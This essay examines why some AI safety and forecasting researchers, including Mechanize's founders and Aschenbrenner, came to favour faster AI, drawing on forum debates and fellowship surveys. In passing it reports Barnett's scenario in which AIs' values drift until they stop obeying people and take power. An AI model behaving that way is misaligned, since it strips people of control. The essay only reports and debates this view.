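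Such a rule would be expensive. Epoch once advertised a job leading a benchmark project at $200,000 a year. Paying three people at that rate to stay out of the industry for a year would cost $600,000, as much as Tallinn's gift to Epoch in January 2025. If the year were unpaid, the rule would deter people with other offers, who are often the people a forecasting institute most wants to hire. A forum reader who made the comparison with government also doubted that the AI safety community could make such restrictions legally binding.

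Some critics want funders to avoid work that helps developers, especially benchmarks that show laboratories where models still fall short. If a funder had refused to support Epoch's benchmarks, the founders of Mechanize might have had less practice in writing and grading tasks. But OpenAI paid for the core of FrontierMath, so a safety funder could have blocked it only by attaching conditions to its general support for Epoch. In March 2025, two months after the dispute, Coefficient Giving instead contributed $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

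The policy would also deprive the public of a great deal of information. A laboratory has private tests and can see its own models' weaknesses, but legislators and outside researchers depend much more on published measurements. Funders could limit the loss by paying for public results while keeping the problems and solutions from developers. Epoch would have to run each test itself, so that a company could learn its final score without using the benchmark to compare hundreds of experimental models. Questions sent through a company's own systems could still leak, and Epoch would need to pay for the computing power.

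In February 2026 Leong called for a competitor to Epoch that people could trust with findings useful to both safety and capabilities work. He still used Epoch's data but said he trusted some of its more subjective judgements less because of what its former staff had done. An Epoch researcher replied that METR, Forethought, the AI Futures Project and several other groups already did overlapping work, and that he would welcome more. A new institute would give readers another check on Epoch's forecasts, but would also train more people in skills that AI laboratories pay for.

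## Why has safety and forecasting training produced advocates of acceleration?

Leong wanted funders to choose researchers more carefully, which would have helped only if Epoch had hired people who already favoured acceleration. If its researchers changed their minds later, no interview could have caught it. If money drew them to acceleration, rules about outside businesses would do more than interviews. All of these causes are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same person, but each implies something different about who turned to acceleration and when.

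| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Selection | They were not very worried about AI when an institute hired them |
| Changed beliefs | They worried at first and gave reasons when they stopped |
| Attention to AGI | The people most convinced that AGI is near turn most often |
| Money and status | Their views shifted once they could expect a reward |
| Skills and contacts | They went where their training was worth most, whatever they believed |
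| Habits of thought | People who extrapolate trends and add up totals turn more often than colleagues who don't |
| Estrangement | The community's hostility came first and the new views followed |

### Who said what, and when

The best evidence is what these people said before they had a company or a fund to defend.

| Date | Person | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Aschenbrenner | Faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction |
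| April 2022 | Besiroglu, with Epoch's other founders | Forecasts should help people decide what to do about AI |
| March 2023 | Aschenbrenner | Hardly anyone works seriously on alignment, but too much caution could help China |
| 2023 | Barnett | People may gradually lose control to AIs, which would be very bad |
| 2023 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work |
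| February 2024 | Barnett | Some plausible versions of utilitarianism recommend acceleration |
| April 2024 | Barnett | Faster AI is plausibly much better than delay |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | The United States must reach superintelligence first |
| April 2025 | Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil | Mechanize will automate the whole economy |

Barnett left the fullest record. In February 2024, he asked in his Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, why effective altruists had not done more to explore the case for speeding up AI. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they generally favour large populations, and AIs could form an enormous one. Barnett called faster AI a kind of "population accelerationism".

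That April, a year before Mechanize launched, he listed the views that set him apart from most effective altruists. He had doubts about a violent takeover and about ranking human values above those of AIs. He also thought alignment would probably be fairly easy and expected society to regulate AI too heavily by default. He would not have accepted a rise of about 40 percentage points in extinction risk to cure ageing, but he thought realistic choices favoured speed. He said he was already spending much of his time arguing against the case for AI risk.

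Kulveit had accused the founders of inventing clever reasons to see harmful work as heroic. When another forum reader objected that they had held similar views well before they started the company, Kulveit disputed this by citing a comment Barnett wrote in 2023. The comment described a scenario in which AI went from producing a tenth of the world's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People would retire and hold power only in name, and the AIs' values would drift until they stopped listening to people. Barnett called this scenario somewhat likely and very bad, and said he was unsure what to do about it. He hoped that people could ask AIs to predict the outcome and help prevent it.

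Kulveit thought the founders had since come to call the outcome inevitable and good, and had forgotten Barnett's ideas about how to avoid it. Barnett answered that his views on some factual and moral questions had changed, but by less than Kulveit inferred. He said the scenario was still his best guess at how AI could go wrong, though he now objected mainly to AIs taking power by force.

The dates rule out the simplest charge against Barnett, that he came to favour acceleration because he owned part of an AI company. Kulveit has a better case about the years before and after. Barnett's emphasis moved from danger to opportunity between the 2023 comment and the 2024 notes. About six months after they had a business to defend, the founders published their argument that nobody can steer technology.

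It is harder to tell when Besiroglu and Erdil came to favour acceleration. Their growth paper is a forecast that readers could take as a warning or as good news. Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never belonged to the AI safety community, but he said so after the launch, when it helped his case. The remark may be true of his opinions, but it fits his career less well, because he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

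Before he joined OpenAI, Aschenbrenner had already published the claims that growth can make people safer and that caution might hand China the lead, both important parts of his later position. Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected him of preparing the essay and the fund while he still worked there, because both appeared within two months of his dismissal. Even if he did plan the business while at OpenAI, he had formed several of his opinions before he joined.

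### Did institutes hire people who were never worried?

Selection is a natural explanation for Epoch, which calls itself neutral. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, saw it as part of AI safety. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) lists Epoch among the larger organisations doing technical or policy work on AI safety. Bergal helps run Coefficient Giving's grants for bringing people into the field, and wrote this almost a year after Mechanize launched. Selection could still explain the outcome, because an institute can hire people for their statistical skills even if its funder regards it as part of AI safety.

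Even programmes that train people specifically for AI safety choose them largely for skill. MATS, a fellowship, places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each round. For its summer 2026 round, MATS ranked applicants to its empirical research track by

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Half of the technical part was machine-learning engineering, and the scoring formula gave worry about AI no weight of its own. Suppose an engineer who would be delighted to see AGI tomorrow gets 9, 9 and 6 out of 10, while a deeply worried applicant gets 7, 6 and 9. The engineer's weighted score is 8.55 and the worried applicant's is 6.95. (The real formula also marked down research experience that was less relevant to the work.) Applicants had to describe their motivation at an earlier stage, and mentors ranked the finalists, so a mentor could still have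 turned the engineer away.

MATS has good reason to emphasize technical skill, since someone who worries about AI but cannot write working code will not discover much about neural networks. But this means some of the people it trains will be about as useful to a capabilities team as to a safety team.

Selection does not explain everyone's views at Epoch, though. Sevilla says he became sceptical of the risks as he learned more, and Barnett's 2023 comment suggests that he took them seriously at the time. Hiring for skill leaves room for people who will favour acceleration, but some of them adopt that view only after joining.

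### Did the evidence change their minds?

Barnett's strongest evidence that alignment would be manageable was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. After testing it for dozens of hours, Barnett judged it more thoughtful, ethical and law-abiding than a large fraction of humans, and able to reason well even about strange moral puzzles that were almost certainly not in its training data. Nobody could have observed this a few years earlier, so it is a respectable reason to change one's mind.

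Barnett also argued that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people could supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, use it to supervise a smarter one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research replied that, if so, GPT-2 should be able to supervise GPT-4 through a chain of intermediate models. As he remembered it, the weak-to-strong paper had tested such chains and found that they helped with chess puzzles but not at all with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Aschenbrenner co-wrote that paper, so Greenblatt was using Aschenbrenner's alignment research to argue against Barnett's optimism.

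Changed beliefs best explain the timing of Barnett's and Sevilla's shifts, but not why these two changed their minds when others did not. Greenblatt had access to the same chatbots and read the same arguments, but he wanted tighter rules than those in force.

### Seeing the prize along with the danger

Someone who expects AGI soon has reason to fear it and also knows something that most investors do not. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared his position to early 2020, when a few people understood how quickly covid would spread. He described using that forecast both to protect himself and to seek a profit: "All I could do is buy masks and short the market." Goldman also reports that, in a podcast interview tied to the fund's launch, he said investors could perhaps make a hundred times their money if the rest of the market suddenly priced in AGI.

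This explains well how Aschenbrenner went from essay to hedge fund, but as a general explanation it fits Erdil poorly. Erdil's early forecast for the automation of remote work was ten times as long as Kokotajlo's, yet Erdil later founded a company to speed automation up, while Kokotajlo left OpenAI and calls for caution. If a vivid sense of approaching AGI led people to favour acceleration, Kokotajlo should have come to favour it before Erdil did.

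Long forecasts may even make acceleration more attractive. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away expects more than a generation of people to die before it arrives, and may reasonably assume that researchers will solve many of the safety problems in that time. If AGI is only four years away, hurrying can do little to save the old and sick, and there is already very little time to make the system safe.

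Avital Balwit shared much of Aschenbrenner's outlook but drew a different practical conclusion. In the month he published *Situational Awareness*, she wrote that the next five years might be the last in which she worked, because AGI could end employment as she knew it. As chief of staff at an AI laboratory, she is hardly a neutral observer, but unlike Aschenbrenner, she did not respond to the forecast by starting a fund.

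### Do these ways of thinking favour speed?

Effective altruists learn to compare outcomes by adding up benefits and harms, often over very large numbers of people. In a February 2024 note, Barnett did this but, unusually, included AIs in the population.

Kokotajlo replied that few effective altruists are strict utilitarians who care only about the sum of pleasure and pain. He asked Barnett whether he had questioned three of those few. If Kokotajlo is right, the community teaches people to make utilitarian calculations but seldom persuades them to accept every conclusion.

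Barnett's style of reasoning can also favour delay. Another reader argued that a 2 per cent better chance of utopia is worth far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. On a simple count of years, the better chance is worth more if utopia would last longer than 500 years, because 2 per cent of 500 is 10. The reader thought that extra time would improve the odds, but Barnett saw no general reason to delay large changes. He asked whether it would have been wise to postpone the industrial revolution to keep options open.

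Barnett's two notes also rest on different moral foundations. In the February note, he sets out what a total utilitarian should think. In the April note, he gives substantial weight to people who already exist, writing that morality is "arbitrary" and that he chooses to value them. A person can hold both views, and a conclusion that follows from both is in one way more secure. But a suspicious reader could answer that someone who reaches the same policy from such different premises may have chosen the policy first. The notes are compatible with either reading.

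Extrapolation doesn't separate the two camps either. Aschenbrenner extended the trend in computing power, and Kokotajlo makes similar forecasts for a living. Readers can use a trend line to estimate a date for AGI, but they still have to decide whether that date is too soon.

### Money, contacts and anger

Barnett and Aschenbrenner held their opinions before they received the money, but the prospect of money could still have influenced them, since people can often tell in advance that a view will be rewarded. According to Goldman, Patrick Collison reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and Nat Friedman got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. By the time Aschenbrenner published his essay, he knew several people rich enough to back him.

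Few of those contacts seem to have come from AI safety. Aschenbrenner had a grant from Tyler Cowen's programme at 17 and wrote for *Works in Progress*, a magazine funded by Stripe, the Collisons' company. Even Shulman had already worked at Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund. Aschenbrenner might well have found investors without working on alignment, though a year at the world's best-known AI laboratory surely made his pitch more convincing.

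For Mechanize the training mattered more, because building benchmarks had taught the founders much of what they later sold. Other safety training is also useful outside safety work. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional contacts. Capabilities teams at AI laboratories value all three. People who change their minds can therefore move into well-paid capabilities jobs, but most people with the same skills never do.

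Money can also draw people into safety work. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that personal grants had removed his last excuse, because he no longer had to ask whether the work was financially responsible. Neel Nanda nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, the trading firm that later invested in Aschenbrenner's fund, but chose a year of safety internships instead and now does research at Google DeepMind. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023.

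Anger at Barnett doesn't explain his views, because he held them before it began. Forum voters gave his April 2024 note a score of 134, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with parts of the note but thanked him for keeping such perspectives in the discussion. People called Barnett a traitor only after he co-founded Mechanize. Even then, he wrote that he still considered himself an effective altruist because he valued evidence, impartiality and concern for animals. He complained that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value that united many members more strongly than any of those principles, and said he had seen much less of this ten years earlier.

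Hostility may still make a turn towards acceleration harder to reverse. To go back, someone whose former colleagues have publicly called him a sellout has to give up a company and return to people who insulted him. But estranged people seem more often to drift away from AI safety than to favour acceleration. One MATS alumnus said the programme had left them feeling they had no place in AI safety, and that their interest and involvement had slowed, but did not mention any wish to speed AI up.

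### What the converts cannot tell us

Five well-known people are enough to suggest explanations but far too few to test them, particularly when nobody has counted the people who had the same training and did something else. Suppose a thousand people train in AI safety and ten become advocates of acceleration, nine of whom habitually extrapolate trends. Looking only at those ten cannot show whether the habit mattered, because that depends on how many of the thousand share it. If 900 do, then 1 per cent of people with the habit became advocates, as did 1 per cent of those without it, and the habit made no difference. If only 450 do, the rates are 2 per cent and about 0.2 per cent, and the habit looks very important.

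Looking only at converts can hide whether training makes people more or less likely to do capabilities work. Each row of the next table describes a different group of 1,000 people who take the same course.

| Who takes the course | In capabilities work without the course | In capabilities work after it | Effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers already heading for the AI industry | 200 | 50 | 150 fewer |
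| Students heading for other fields | 10 | 50 | 40 more |

Either way, the 50 would tell a journalist that they had trained in AI safety and now build more powerful AI. Real programmes take both kinds of people. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had left a job as a machine-learning engineer to take part. Another probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure whether that was a good thing.

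Seventy-two people answered the MATS survey, or 46 per cent of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of those who answered, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person, or 1.4 per cent, worked on capabilities.

That last figure was originally 7 per cent, based on five people. MATS removed two who had not finished the programme before the survey's cut-off and two who had answered after it collected the data for its statistics. Restoring the two late respondents gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1 per cent, but MATS considers this misleading because other alumni also answered late. Some people on safety teams at large laboratories ticked both alignment and capabilities, which also makes the two categories harder to separate.

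The roughly 85 alumni who did not answer matter more than any of these corrections. If one in ten of them had gone into capabilities work, the true share would be about 6 per cent. People who have left the field are probably less willing to fill in its surveys, and MATS warns that its 2025 survey heavily over-represents engaged and successful alumni. In a later forum discussion, someone from MATS said that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by eight to one, whereas the 2024 survey implies a ratio of 56 to one.

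For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, which avoided the problem of unanswered surveys. He estimated that around 80 per cent still worked in AI safety and that about 4.5 per cent (some 30 people) worked at leading AI laboratories outside the safety teams. Some of those 30 may not work on capabilities, since laboratories also employ lawyers and policy staff. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, so it may miss some who turned against the field. Clay judged by eye what counted as AI safety, and he calls the results a rough direction rather than a conclusion.

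The low numbers leaving for industry may also reflect a lack of offers. MATS reported that most of one group that stayed on for extra research in 2024 had hoped to join a leading laboratory, but it found no clear case of anyone who had done so as planned. Some presumably wanted safety jobs. As laboratories hire more people, the share who leave for industry could rise without anyone's opinions changing.

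A reasonable estimate from this evidence is that between 1 and 10 per cent of trainees work on capabilities, but this does not measure how many favour acceleration. MATS asked alumni about jobs and publications, and Clay looked at employers, but neither asked whether people wanted AI to arrive sooner. An engineer at a laboratory may privately hope for a pause, while Sevilla, who wants faster development, runs a research institute supported by safety funders. To count supporters of acceleration carefully, researchers would have to ask trainees directly, ideally when they start training and again some years later.

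Epoch's rate looks higher than the fellowships'. Its 2022 report listed 13 staff. If it had tripled in size by 2025, the three people who founded Mechanize would still have been about 8 per cent of its staff. But they left together for one company, which is closer to one event than to three, and if one of them had persuaded the others that they should all stay, the rate would have been zero.

The converts' colleagues are the closest thing to a comparison group, and most of them took other paths. Lennart Heim, who founded Epoch with Besiroglu, went into AI governance, and Aschenbrenner's colleagues at the Future Fund included MacAskill and Balwit. They had similar information to the converts and many of the same friends, so personal differences probably explain the split better than training does.

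Funders' own studies have the opposite bias. Bergal describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder was supporting, and a quarter named a university group. This is fair evidence that such programmes change careers, though the funder found many respondents through the programmes. The survey provides no evidence about people whom the same groups inspired to do something the funder would regret. Bergal accepts that recruiting can do harm by "empowering individuals who ultimately make the ecosystem worse", but thinks the benefits have been much larger. She also lists *Situational Awareness*, which urges America to win the AI race, among popular works on AI safety for broad audiences. The essay may therefore be bringing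 new people into AI safety, even though its author is accused of abandoning the field.

People who run training programmes have known about this danger for years. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (Kidd, 2023) calls it a real and important worry that such programmes might encourage people who end up advancing capabilities. One common defence is that safety researchers are so scarce that the field gains even if many trainees go on to work on capabilities. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each side, the ratio would improve from ten to one to seven to one. That helps if safety depends on the ratio, but if it depends on how many years remain before AGI, the extra 500 capabilities researchers make matters worse, and the safety researchers have to achieve enough to make up for it.

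Headcounts also give every trainee equal weight, although one founder can matter more than a hundred employees. Some critics count DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of early efforts to get talented people to think about existential risk, and conclude that those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Defenders reply that if the movement is to blame for the laboratories, it also deserves credit for much of the current work to make AI safe. They doubt that AI would have arrived much later without the movement, and think the world would have been less prepared.
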